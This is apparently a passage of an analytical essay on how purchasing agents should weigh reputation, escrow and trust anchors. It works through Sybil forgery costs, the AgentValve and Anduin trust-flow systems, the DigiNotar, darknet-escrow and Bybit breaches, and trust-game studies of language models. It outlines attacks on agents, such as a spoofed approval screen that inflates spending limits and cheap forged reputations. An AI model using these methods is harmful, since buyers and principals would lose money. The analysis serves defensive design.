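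The hardest case is a seller that does real work to earn a good reputation it plans to abuse. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Over the next two years, they did useful work and became a maintainer, while other accounts pressed the original maintainer to share control. Those accounts may well have belonged to the same people. Releases in February and March 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker take over some Linux servers.

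Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. The affected versions hadn't yet reached most widely used releases of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who was behind "Jia Tan", the name used by the maintainer who planted the backdoor.

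Most of Jia Tan's record was genuine, so checking it for fake entries wouldn't have exposed the plan. Building that reputation took two years of programming, but access to so many servers could have been worth far more than that work. A purchasing agent faces a milder version of this problem when a seller who has done fifty $100 jobs well asks for $20,000 in advance.

### Measuring trust as a flow

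Some systems try to limit what a forger can gain instead of identifying every fake. They treat trust as a network in which each link has a limit, such as the most one party would risk on another. The maximum flow from a buyer to a seller is the largest total that can pass along the links between them without exceeding any link's limit.

Suppose the buyer already deals with a printer and a translator. Both know an honest data cleaner. The translator also slightly trusts a customer that is really a fake identity run by a dishonest cleaner.

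| Link | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyer → printer | $80 |
| Buyer → translator | $60 |
| Printer → honest cleaner | $50 |
| Translator → honest cleaner | $70 |
| Translator → fake customer | $20 |
| Fake customer → dishonest cleaner | $1,000 |

At most $50 can reach the honest cleaner through the printer, because the printer's link to the cleaner has the lower limit. Another $60 can pass through the translator, where the buyer's own link has the lower limit. The maximum flow is $110, so the network supports the $100 job.

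The dishonest cleaner can receive at most $20 because, although the fake customer vouches for $1,000, nobody honest trusts the fake customer with more than $20. Creating another 999 fake customers who all vouch for each other wouldn't change this. The forger can raise the limit only by winning more trust from someone honest. If it tricked the translator into extending $200 of trust, the flow would rise only to $60, because that is all the buyer trusts the translator with.

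The network must also track payments in progress. If the buyer pays the honest cleaner $100, with $50 going along each route, only $10 remains on the buyer's link to the translator. Until that job ends, the dishonest cleaner can get at most $10 from this buyer. Without this tracking, a forger could use the same $20 of trust to collect from the buyer repeatedly.

### AgentValve and Anduin

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) turns this idea into a payment system for agents. A program on the blockchain allows a payment only if the trust links between buyer and seller can support it, and reserves the amount on every link it uses. The program releases the reserved trust for later payments if the buyer is satisfied, and permanently removes it if the buyer complains. Honest buyers can therefore never have more at risk with dishonest sellers than the total trust that honest participants have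 extended to those sellers.

A malicious buyer could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest participants. AgentValve makes this expensive by requiring the attacker to pay honest sellers before it can damage that trust. If a payment can pass along at most four links, the attacker can destroy at most three dollars of that trust for each dollar it has paid to honest sellers.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from 2026 Ethereum transactions, with artificial payments and attacks. Losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 Sybil identities. This is better evidence that the software works than that the limit would hold in real markets, because the test built in the assumptions that mathematically guarantee the limit.

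The system assumes that its initial set of trusted participants is honest and that honest buyers report on their jobs before a deadline. The deadline is a problem for the $100 job, where the buyer may take a month to discover that the seller guessed the missing values. If the buyer has already approved the work, the seller can use the same trust for another theft. A patient cheat can also earn more trust by doing good work. AgentValve would limit its theft to the trust it had earned, but that may be a lot.

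*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses flow to rank sellers rather than to approve payments. It needs no ratings. It finds other buyers who have paid the same sellers as a given buyer, and the other sellers they have paid. Suppose the buyer has often paid a translator, and another of the translator's customers has paid a data cleaner. The data cleaner then gets a score that depends on the size of the payments linking it to the buyer.

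A forger can create thousands of fake customers and have them pay its own seller, which costs only transaction fees because the money comes back. But those customers count toward the seller's score only if they have also paid sellers the buyer already uses, and the forger doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the forged score can't exceed the amount the forger spends this way, however many identities it creates.

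The study tested three versions of the system on x402 payments across 16 blockchains. The full dataset had 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent. For 813 buyers who later tried a new seller, the study checked how highly the system had ranked that seller. It also calculated what it would cost to put a dishonest seller at the top of the buyers' lists.

| Ranking method | How often it ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching the top 25 for all 813 buyers |
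|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, best-performing version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted the buyers' choices about as well as the standard method and made first place 23 times as expensive to forge. But the absolute cost is still low, at about $10 a buyer, so the forger would make a large profit if each buyer then prepaid for a $100 job. Capturing the largest single buyer cost only $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent in the previous 90 days. A protection that makes sense for one-cent payments may be far too weak for data cleaning.

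The true cost may be even lower, since the forger receives the services it pays for and may have a use for them. The proof also assumes that the forger doesn't control any seller the buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has paid the forger's seller. The proof doesn't cover a seller that behaves well for a year and then cheats.

Ramji and colleagues measured whether the system could predict which seller a buyer would pay next, not whether that seller delivered. Buyers with similar tastes can all choose the same bad seller. Repeat payments are some evidence of satisfaction, but about half the buyer-seller links in their data consisted of a single payment.

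Both teams have commercial ties to the markets they study. Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 payments use. The AgentValve team comes from Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs, a blockchain company, and Google has developed its own protocols for agents. These ties don't make the proofs wrong, but they are a reason to want independent tests before relying on the systems, especially tests with attackers who don't behave as the model assumes.

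### What the filters cost honest newcomers

A filter that stops new Sybil identities will usually hurt honest newcomers too, because both have a new wallet, few customers and no connections to anyone the buyer trusts.

Each of these defences burdens newcomers differently. Quicknode's filter discounts the opinions of new reviewers, so a new seller gets little credit for serving other newcomers well. Under AgentValve, a new seller can pay one of the trusted participants for its first link. A seller that earns $30 a job would need four jobs to recover a $100 fee. The trusted participants would also have a reason to admit anyone who pays. Anduin gives a buyer no score for a new seller until another buyer who shares a supplier with them has tried that seller, and a buyer with no history gets no rankings.

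Established sellers can also be missing from a buyer's list. In the Anduin test, which included only sellers that at least two buyers had paid, the list lacked the buyer's next seller 9% of the time with 90 days of history and about 30% of the time with 15 days. The problem could be worse in a network based on ERC-8004 ratings, where the forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that agents rarely rate each other and that the network of ratings is sparse.

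The buyer should use these filters to decide how much to risk without protection. It can pay a well-connected seller in advance and offer escrow to a newcomer, whose missing connections should not be treated as evidence of dishonesty.

### Comparing the cost of forgery with the value at stake

Before relying on any signal, the buyer's agent should work out the cheapest way to fake it and compare the cost with what a cheat could gain. Each kind of fake evidence in this table would look like a record of ten successful jobs.

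| Evidence | Cheapest way to produce it dishonestly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ratings on Base with no proof of payment | Rate the seller from other wallets | About $0.03 |
| Ten paid $100 jobs on a marketplace with a 5% fee | Have the seller hire itself | $50 |
| Ten $100 jobs for buyers the agent knows to be independent | Do the work properly, then cheat later | Less than nothing, since the seller earns $300 |

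The gain from forgery should include everything the seller could take before buyers learn of the fraud. If the same forged record could win 20 prepaid jobs in a day, the seller could collect $2,000, and even evidence that costs $500 to fake would be too weak. Genuine work for independent buyers is still the best evidence of the three, because it shows that the seller can do the job and takes time to accumulate. But a patient cheat could also build up such a record, so the agent should compare the new job with the largest one the seller has honestly completed.

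The full check could go like this:

1. Confirm each credential with its issuer, and confirm that it belongs to this seller and covers this kind of work.
2. Set aside ratings with no evidence of a transaction, and count reviewers who appear to share an owner as one.
3. Estimate the cost of faking what remains, including any profit the seller would make along the way.
4. Estimate how much the seller could take from everyone who would accept this evidence before the first complaint appears.
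5. If faking the evidence costs less than the seller could take, assume that every cheat has it, and give it no weight in favour of trust.
6. Calculate the probability of delivery from the evidence that is left, and compare it with the trust threshold.

Suppose a data cleaner has an average score of 95 from 12 ratings. Eight come from wallets with the same funder and mention no payment. Three cite payments of $20 each from wallets the agent knows nothing about. The last comes from a firm the buyer has dealt with for years, which paid $40 for a similar job and confirms it was happy with the result.

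The first eight ratings would cost about 2 cents to fake. If the marketplace charges a 5% fee, faking the three small payments would cost $3. The total is far less than the $100 at stake, so the agent gives these 11 ratings no weight. An honest seller could easily have the same record, so the agent doesn't treat it as evidence of fraud.

The agent is left with one successful job to count. If half the sellers in this market deliver, the agent can treat that as a starting record of five successes in ten jobs. Adding the seller's one success makes six out of 11, or 55%. The agent should take the market's delivery rate from its principal's own purchases or another source that sellers can't inflate. Because 55% is below the 67% threshold for paying $100 in advance, the buyer shouldn't pay this seller that way. With the escrow arrangement described earlier, the threshold is only 17%, so the seller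 is well worth hiring.

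## Preparing for failure of the trust infrastructure

Escrow can make it worth hiring a data cleaner that is only 55% likely to deliver, but the buyer then has to rely on the escrow. The other tools also shift the buyer's reliance. Instead of judging a hundred sellers, the buyer depends on a few trust anchors, such as the company that holds the money, the marketplace that checks principals' names, and the software in which a user approves payments.

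Trusting one escrow company instead of a hundred sellers is usually worthwhile, because one company is easier to examine closely. But a dishonest seller can cheat only its own customers, while the failure of a trust anchor affects everyone who relies on it, often on the same day. An intruder may take it over, it may go offline, or its operator may steal the money.

### How reliable escrow has to be

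With working escrow, the buyer in the $100 job gains $50 if the seller delivers and loses $10 on average if it doesn't. Suppose that escrow fails with probability *b*, and that the buyer then loses the full $100 and gets no dataset, however honest the seller is. If *p* is the chance that the seller is honest, the job is worth

(1 − *b*)(60*p* − 10) − 100*b*.

This is positive whenever

*p* > (10 + 100*b*/(1 − *b*)) / 60.

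| Chance that escrow fails | Buyer's trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 33% | 100% |

A 1% escrow failure rate barely changes the threshold. But if escrow fails more than a third of the time, no seller is worth hiring through it, because even one certain to deliver would leave the buyer worse off on average.

Escrow can become a bad idea well before that point if the seller is reliable. Paying in advance earns the buyer $35 on average when the seller is 90% likely to deliver. Escrow raises this to $44 if it never fails, but the advantage disappears if escrow fails more than about 6% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, the buyer does better to skip escrow if the seller is more than about 98% likely to deliver without it.

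### A thousand jobs at once

Suppose the buyer places 1,000 of these jobs, each with a 1% chance that escrow fails. The expected loss of payments is $1,000, whether the failures are independent or have a common cause.

Say a buyer pays $100 each for a batch of 1,000 jobs, and each job has a 1% chance of failing and losing the buyer's money. If the failures are independent, about ten jobs will fail, and the buyer will usually lose between $400 and $1,600. The buyer would lose more than $2,000 in fewer than one in 500 batches. If all the jobs depend on one escrow operator that either works or doesn't, the buyer has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing all $100,000.

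A principal with $50,000 in the bank can easily absorb the independent failures, but the shared failure would ruin it. If half the sellers deliver and escrow works, each job makes $20 on average, so even a richer principal would need five good batches to earn back the loss from a shared failure.

Shared failures are also much harder to predict. A buyer can estimate the failure rate fairly well from a thousand jobs whose failures are independent, but a thousand jobs that succeed or fail together are closer to a single observation. An operator with a 1% chance of collapsing each month has a 70% chance of surviving three years, and one with an 8% monthly chance still has a 5% chance of doing so. Customer reviews don't help much, because all the customers have observed the same operator's record.

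### A forged certificate for Google

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities. When someone visits a site, the browser checks a certificate that links the site's name to a public key. In 2011, browsers generally accepted a certificate for any site from any authority they trusted, so an intruder at DigiNotar could impersonate companies that had never been its customers.

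Fox-IT, a security company that DigiNotar had called in, investigated the breach for the Dutch government and reported its findings in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

| Date in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder enters the outer part of DigiNotar's network |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first forged certificates |
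| 19 July | A routine check finds forged certificates, and DigiNotar revokes the ones it knows about |
| 4 August | Large-scale use of a forged Google certificate begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A Gmail user posts a warning that his browser has shown him |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government publicly withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

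The investigators identified 531 forged certificates and warned that there could be more. Requests to check the Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since people can share an address or use several. Whoever ran the attack could probably read the victims' email and steal their passwords.

Several fairly ordinary measures would have limited the damage. The check that found the forgeries compared issued certificates with DigiNotar's office records, but it was out of order until 19 July. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately to customers or the authorities. A public warning on 19 July would have come 16 days before the mass interception began.

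DigiNotar also kept its logs on the same servers they were meant to monitor, and the intruder tampered with the logs. Nobody could then tell which certificates were genuine, so all of them became suspect. An intruder needed an active signing key to issue certificates. The smartcard that activated the key for one group of retail-payment certificates reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, which would have protected that key.

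DigiNotar's own status server made things worse. Browsers could use it to check whether a certificate was still valid, and at first it returned a positive answer even for certificates that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. On 1 September, DigiNotar switched the server to a list of known valid certificates, which effectively revoked every unknown one. An agent that checks a seller's credential should confirm that the issuer has a record of it, not just that it is missing from a list of revoked credentials.

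Google's Chrome browser eventually caught the forgery through a second check, a set of extra rules about which certificates to accept for Google's own sites. Those rules triggered the warning that the Gmail user posted.

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed after the breach, applies a more general check. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs designed so that nobody can remove an entry undetected. Browsers that enforce the system reject any certificate that lacks proof that a log has accepted it. A company can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. With this system, Google could have seen DigiNotar's forged certificate before its first known use on 27 July, a month before the user's complaint.

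Public logs of issued certificates don't stop an authority from issuing a bad one, and they help only if somebody is watching them. The same approach would suit a marketplace that certifies the principals behind agents. If the marketplace published every credential it issued, a data-cleaning firm could spot an agent that falsely claimed to work for the firm. But a thief could still collect payment for many $100 jobs in the hours before the firm noticed.

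### Escrow operators who kept the money

Darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal goods through hidden websites, show what can happen when an escrow operator steals the money it holds. Customers depend on the operator to be honest, and they can't easily go to the police if it steals from them.

In March 2015 one of these markets, Evolution, suddenly closed and took the money it held in escrow, as *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) describes.

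The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Germans Who Allegedly Operated Dark Web Marketplace* describes a similar failure at Wall Street Market, a dark web marketplace with about 5,400 sellers and 1.15 million customers. On 16 April 2019, sellers found that they couldn't collect the money their customers had placed in escrow. Prosecutors allege that the administrators had moved about $11 million from escrow and user accounts to their own accounts. German police arrested three men about a week later.

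*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) looks at 31 such markets. Twelve had ended in an exit scam, where the operators disappear with their customers' money. Police had raided nine, three had closed voluntarily, and seven were still running. So half of the 24 markets that had closed ended in theft by their operators. That proportion is a poor estimate of the risk of theft by a licensed escrow company with named directors, and it counts markets rather than transactions.

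The incentives generalize better than the rate does. Suppose an escrow operator charges 2% and holds $100,000 for the buyer's 1,000 jobs. It earns $2,000 each round if it is honest, but it could steal the $100,000. If δ is the operator's discount factor, honesty is at least as profitable as theft only if 2,000/(1 − δ) is at least 100,000, which requires a δ of at least 0.98. The seller in the $100 job needed a δ of only 0.7 because it earned $30 for every $100 it could steal.

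An operator this close to the line may change its mind quickly. A rising risk of arrest lowers δ, and a sudden rush of customers increases the money it can take today without guaranteeing future fees. Both seem to have happened at Wall Street Market, where prosecutors say the theft followed a large influx of new users and came just as police had begun to dismantle the market.

Releasing money faster would reduce what an operator can steal. If the buyer places 1,000 jobs over a month and the operator holds each payment for a month, about $100,000 is at risk by the end. Holding each payment for only three days reduces the amount at risk to about $10,000 at any time. But faster release conflicts with keeping some money back until late faults appear, so a buyer whose dataset takes a long time to check has to risk either theft by the operator or paying in full for faulty data.

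Some darknet sellers asked buyers to release the money before the goods arrived. That protects the seller from the market's operator but exposes the buyer to the seller. A better arrangement gives the buyer, the seller and the operator one key each and requires any two keys to move the payment. The operator then can't take the money alone, and the buyer and seller can still settle if the operator vanishes. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) notes that operators controlled the escrow in only some markets but had full control over customers' deposits. A buyer should therefore leave no spare balance with an operator, even if the escrow is well designed.

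Sellers face this risk too. If the operator disappears after the data cleaner has delivered its work but before it is paid, the data cleaner loses the $100, even though the buyer may already have the dataset.

### Three approvals from one screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a wallet that required at least three people to approve every transfer. The approvers all used the website of Safe{Wallet}, a supplier of shared wallets, to see what they were approving, so the safeguard depended on that one website.

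Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers got in through the computer of a developer at Safe. They altered the code of Safe's website so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. The altered code was live between 19 and 21 February 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). On 21 February, Bybit's approvers signed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets but was actually a change that gave the attackers control of the reserve.

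The attackers took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, Ethereum's currency. Five days later, the FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) and asked exchanges and other companies to block the stolen funds. By then the attackers had converted some of the money and spread it across thousands of addresses.

If three approvers each had an independent 10% chance of missing a bad transfer, all three would miss only one in 1,000. But when all three read the same falsified screen, the second and third approvals add very little. The signatures were genuine, so checking them wouldn't have exposed the fraud.

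*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends checking each transaction with a separate program on a separate computer. It also suggests delaying large transfers and limiting where the money can go. The firm wrote this four days after the theft and admits that it was partly guessing about Bybit's practices. It believed malware had infected the approvers' own devices, but The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports an investigation that traced the attack to Safe. A check on a separate computer would have been useful in either case.

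Rivas and colleagues add that an internal service could have checked each transaction against fixed rules. They also note that some of the approvers' devices may have shown only unreadable data, and that Bybit had previously approved a similar transaction that was legitimate. So telling people to read more carefully probably wouldn't have been enough. A rule such as "this wallet can send money only to these addresses, and nobody can change its program without a two-day wait" works even if nobody is paying attention, as long as the attackers can't change the rule too.

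Agent purchases have a similar weak point. In AP2, the user confirms the agent's spending limits on a trusted screen, and ordinary code checks every later step against them. If an attacker altered that screen to show a limit of $100 while the user signed a limit of $10,000, every later check would pass. Escrow programs can have this problem too. A program that nobody can change won't divert the buyer's money, but many have an administrator who can replace the code, and the escrow is then only as safe as that administrator's approvals.

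None of these three failures involved AI agents, but agents are coming to rely on shared systems of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026, and over 160 million payments processed by x402 in the year before June 2026. Copies of one purchasing agent also tend to use the same wallet software and list of trusted issuers, so an attacker who defeats one copy's checks can probably defeat the others'.

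### Limiting what one anchor can lose

The simplest defence is to cap how much the principal has at risk with any one anchor. Suppose the buyer never keeps more than $10,000 with an escrow operator. It can run 100 jobs at a time, and if each ties up the money for three days, it can still finish all 1,000 in a month. The most it can lose in one failure falls from $100,000 to $10,000, which is half the profit from a good batch.

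The cap has to cover all of a principal's agents together. A thousand agents that each follow a sensible limit of $100 can still have $100,000 with the same operator. The cap must also be set where an attacker who controls the anchor can't raise it, such as in the principal's own payment account.

AgentValve enforces a different kind of cap, which limits how much honest buyers can have at risk with dishonest sellers. Approving a common payment would cost an estimated 4 to 21 cents, which is trivial for a $100 job but far too much for a one-cent payment. The guarantee also depends on the initial trusted participants being honest and the blockchain being secure, so a buyer would still want a separate cap on how much it has at risk in the whole system.

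If 1,000 jobs have to run at once, the buyer can split them among ten operators. If each operator has a 1% chance of failing, the expected loss is still $1,000. The chance that at least one operator fails rises to 9.6%, but each failure costs only $10,000.

Splitting the $100,000 among ten operators works only if they fail independently. If half of each operator's 1% risk comes from wallet software that all ten use, there is still a 0.5% chance of losing the whole amount. Separate company names are weak evidence of independence, so the buyer should ask who supplies each operator's wallet software, computing and identity checks, and whether one person can approve changes at more than one of them.

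### When a second anchor makes things worse

A second anchor can also check the first one's work. Whether this makes the buyer safer depends on how the buyer combines their answers. Suppose each anchor that checks sellers' identities has a 1% chance of being controlled by an attacker and a separate 1% chance of being offline, and that the anchors fail independently.

| Rule for accepting a seller's credential | Chance that a forgery can pass | Chance that an outage blocks an honest seller |
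|---|---|---|
| One checker approves | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two approves | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two approve | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three approve | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Accepting approval from either of two checkers, instead of relying on one, nearly doubles the risk of forgery. Browsers in 2011 had a much larger version of this problem because one careless authority was enough to let someone forge a certificate. If a browser trusted 100 authorities, each with a 0.1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be almost 10%.

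Two out of three is the best general rule in the table, but it costs three times as much as one checker and depends heavily on the checkers being independent. If they shared a supplier with a 0.5% chance of compromise, the risk of forgery would rise from 0.03% to about 0.5%, and the buyer would be paying for checkers that were together only about as reliable as that supplier.

A second check against escrow failure may not be worth buying for a $100 job. If the check costs $1 and prevents every failure, it breaks even at a 1% failure rate, because it saves an average of $1 in lost payments. At the same failure rate, it would save an average of $100 on a $10,000 job. A principal may also pay for the check on small jobs if it has many running at once and couldn't survive losing them all.

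### Revoking credentials during an outage

When an issuer learns that a credential has been stolen, it has to tell everyone to stop accepting it. In the simplest design, the buyer's agent asks the issuer's server before each purchase whether the credential is still valid. But the server may be down, and a thief who can interfere with the agent's connection can make it look down. If the agent goes ahead whenever it gets no answer, the thief can use the stolen credential by blocking the check.

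Credentials that expire quickly are more robust. Suppose the marketplace gives each seller a signed credential that lasts 24 hours and renews it daily. The buyer's agent can check the signature and expiry time without contacting anyone. The marketplace revokes a credential by not renewing it. A short outage doesn't interrupt trade, because credentials issued that morning still work.

A credential's lifetime limits how much a thief can take. If the buyer's agents place ten $100 jobs an hour with a seller whose credential has been stolen, a 24-hour lifetime puts up to $24,000 at risk and a one-hour lifetime up to $1,000. But with one-hour credentials, an hour-long outage stops everyone. A marketplace could reasonably accept 24-hour credentials for small jobs and require a fresh check for large ones.

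An intruder who controls the issuer can renew any credential, so buyers need a way to drop the issuer itself. After the DigiNotar breach, browser makers stopped trusting the company. An agent's operator needs an equivalent, such as a signed update that removes an issuer from the trusted list in every copy of the agent. The update channel should not depend on the issuer, and it should have more protection than an ordinary software setting because an attacker could also use it to add a false issuer.

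Dropping an issuer hurts its honest customers too. Dutch government services used DigiNotar's certificates, and most of the remaining public ones stayed valid until 1 November, about two months after the government withdrew its trust. The tax administration kept some longer, with extra security measures. A trust anchor that can't be switched off without serious disruption is especially dangerous, so a marketplace should have a replacement issuer ready and test it before an emergency.

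### Stopping or falling back

When a check is unavailable, the agent should treat the evidence as missing and recalculate without it, rather than assume the check would have given its usual result.

| What is unavailable | What the buyer's agent can do about the $100 job |
|---|---|
| Escrow | Pay in advance only if other evidence puts the seller above 67%, and only up to a small limit. Otherwise wait |
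| Reputation records | Use escrow and assume the seller is average for the market |
| Proof of who the seller is | Treat it as a newcomer and use escrow |
| The screen where the user approves spending | Make no purchases that need a new approval |

An attacker may cause an outage to push agents into trading with weaker protection. If a thousand agents respond to an escrow outage by each prepaying one seller $100, a cheat who can take the escrow service offline could collect $100,000. The fallback limit should therefore be a total, shared by all the principal's agents, that the principal would accept losing in full. Because the agents may not be able to communicate during the outage, the principal can divide this total in advance, for example by letting ten named agents spend $100 each and telling the others to wait.

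Waiting often costs little when an agent suspects that an escrow operator is compromised. Suppose the agent sees signs of a compromise just before it places 1,000 jobs, and a day's delay would cost $1 a job. Waiting would cost $1,000 if the operator is sound and save $100,000 if it isn't, so the agent should wait if it thinks the chance of a compromise is above about 1%. If waiting would instead mean losing the jobs and their $20,000 profit, the agent should wait only if the chance is above about 17%.

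This makes false alarms a problem. A competitor could spread rumours about an honest operator, and thousands of agents with the same rule would leave within minutes. An agent can sensibly stop new deposits on weak evidence, but it should require better evidence before it cancels jobs that sellers have already started. It also needs a rule for starting again, preferably with a few small jobs, because an intruder who still controls the anchor can announce that everything is fine.

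### The case for a central operator

The discussion so far arguably makes central operators look worse than they are. An operator that sees every transaction can notice a seller taking 20 prepaid jobs in a day, which no single buyer could see. It can then freeze the seller's account and, in some systems, reverse the payments. Bybit had no one who could do that, so the FBI had to ask many separate companies to block the money.

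The benefit of using an operator can easily exceed the cost of its occasional failure. Suppose an operator's fraud detection raises the share of sellers who deliver from 50% to 60%. With working escrow, the increase is worth $6 a job, or $6,000 over 1,000 jobs. A 1% chance that the operator fails costs about $1,260 on average, including the lost profit. A buyer that refused to use the operator because of the shared risk would be worse off in most years and on average.

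Centralization also limited the damage from DigiNotar. A few browser makers could protect most users worldwide by changing their own lists of which certificates to trust. Chrome blocked a list of known forged certificates on 31 August, two days after DigiNotar revoked the forged Google certificate. A system with no one in charge would probably have reacted more slowly.

But an operator can keep its promise to refund customers only if it has the money. A reserve of $20,000 would cover 20 times the usual losses if the 1,000 jobs failed independently, but only a fifth of the losses if they all failed together. An operator that has stolen the money won't pay refunds at all. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* contrasts cryptocurrency with US bank deposits, which a federal agency insures up to $250,000. Depositors at a failed bank can get their money back because the insurer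 keeps its funds outside that bank.

An intruder who gains the power to reverse payments could also take back money from honest sellers, and the operator's own staff could misuse that power. A waiting period for reversals, with notice to both sides, would reduce these risks but would slow refunds.

For most buyers of $100 jobs, the sensible choice is probably one good central operator with outside insurance, plus a cap on how much of their money the operator holds. Additional trust anchors are worth their cost when the jobs are larger or the principal can't limit its total exposure to an amount it can afford to lose.

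## Setting and testing how much an agent trusts by default

An agent with working escrow, a seller's full record and a firm that accepts liability is in a much better position than a sender in a one-off laboratory trust game, who knows nothing about the other player and can't recover money that player keeps. Whether the agent should trust more readily than people trust strangers depends largely on whether it can tell when those safeguards are working.

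### The case for more trust and the case for less

Escrow leaves the agent with less to lose, so it can accept a less reliable seller. Paying the data cleaner in advance makes sense only if it is at least 67% likely to deliver, but with escrow the threshold is 17%. In a market where half the sellers deliver, an agent that used escrow but still insisted on 67% would turn them all down and give up an average of $20 a job.

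The agent can also read a seller's whole history, which most shoppers don't do, and it need not share people's dislike of betrayal. People seem to miss good deals. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studied markets for expert services in which customers can't judge what they need, as with many car repairs. Even when liability rules protected customers from a bad repair, about 20% of the human customers stayed away from human experts.

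However, reputations are easy to forge. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that one attacker can manipulate agents' reputations by using many identities or trading with itself.

Copies of an agent also repeat each other's mistakes. A person who falls for a fake escrow site is more careful next time, but a thousand copies can all fall for it before anyone corrects them.

The principal pays for these losses and may never have agreed to the risk, which is a good reason to let principals set the limits. But they may not choose the right amount of caution. They will probably notice too much trust sooner than too little, because their bank statements show every theft but not the profitable deals their agents turned down.

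### A high default or a high rate of checked trust

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because "trusting more" can describe two different agents. One hires any seller that offers escrow. The other first confirms with the escrow company that the account exists, and hires just as many of the sellers whose escrow is real.

Suppose half the sellers deliver, checking that an escrow is real costs $1, and a buyer that pays into a fake one always loses $100. The table shows the buyer's average profit per offer received.

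| Share of escrow offers that are fake | Trusts every escrow | Checks first | Refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | $19 | $0 |
| 5% | $14 | $18 | $0 |
| 30% | −$16 | $13 | $0 |

The check is worth doing once more than 1% of escrow offers are fake. An agent that skips it may also raise that share, because forgers will target agents that don't check.

So once the agent has confirmed the safeguards, it should rely on more sellers than a cautious person would, but it should start from a low default when it hasn't. With nothing confirmed, it is in the same position as the sender in a laboratory trust game. It should probably risk less than the half of their money that people usually send, because some of what they send is generosity.

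### How much language models trust

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared three early chatbots, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, with 82 women who had played similar games. The chatbots were queried between November 2023 and January 2024. In the one-off game, the models and the women all sent about half their points on average.

The similarity disappeared when the game lasted several rounds. If a woman's partner returned 10 percentage points more, she sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly changed what they sent, and Claude sent slightly less. Each model played both sides of the game itself, which may partly explain this. But an agent that sends the human average to honest and dishonest partners alike lacks a more useful part of human behaviour, which is adjusting to what the partner returns.

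Li and colleagues used a cleaner design in which models played ten rounds with a scripted receiver that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled money. The table shows how much of the maximum possible profit two of the models earned.

| Model and its instruction | Receiver returns nothing | Receiver returns half | Receiver returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
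| o3-mini, maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | 57% | 99% | 98% |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When told to maximise profit, o3-mini sent little or nothing to anyone, which was ideal against a cheat but costly with an honest partner. When told to seek risk, it sent everything, even to a receiver that never gave anything back. DeepSeek-R1 was better at testing the receiver with small amounts and adjusting. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a few words in a prompt can affect how much an agent sends more than the counterpart's conduct does.

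Newer measurements vary even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Its trust index ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper compares this index with the human habit of sending about half.

Affonso's figures show how much cooperation can change from one of a developer's models to the next. The games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with its GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Model size explains some of OpenAI's fall, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Even so, a firm that replaces the model behind its purchasing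 agent could easily change how much the agent trusts without meaning to.

A buyer that judged a model by its first nine rounds could also badly misjudge what it would do in the tenth and last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people.

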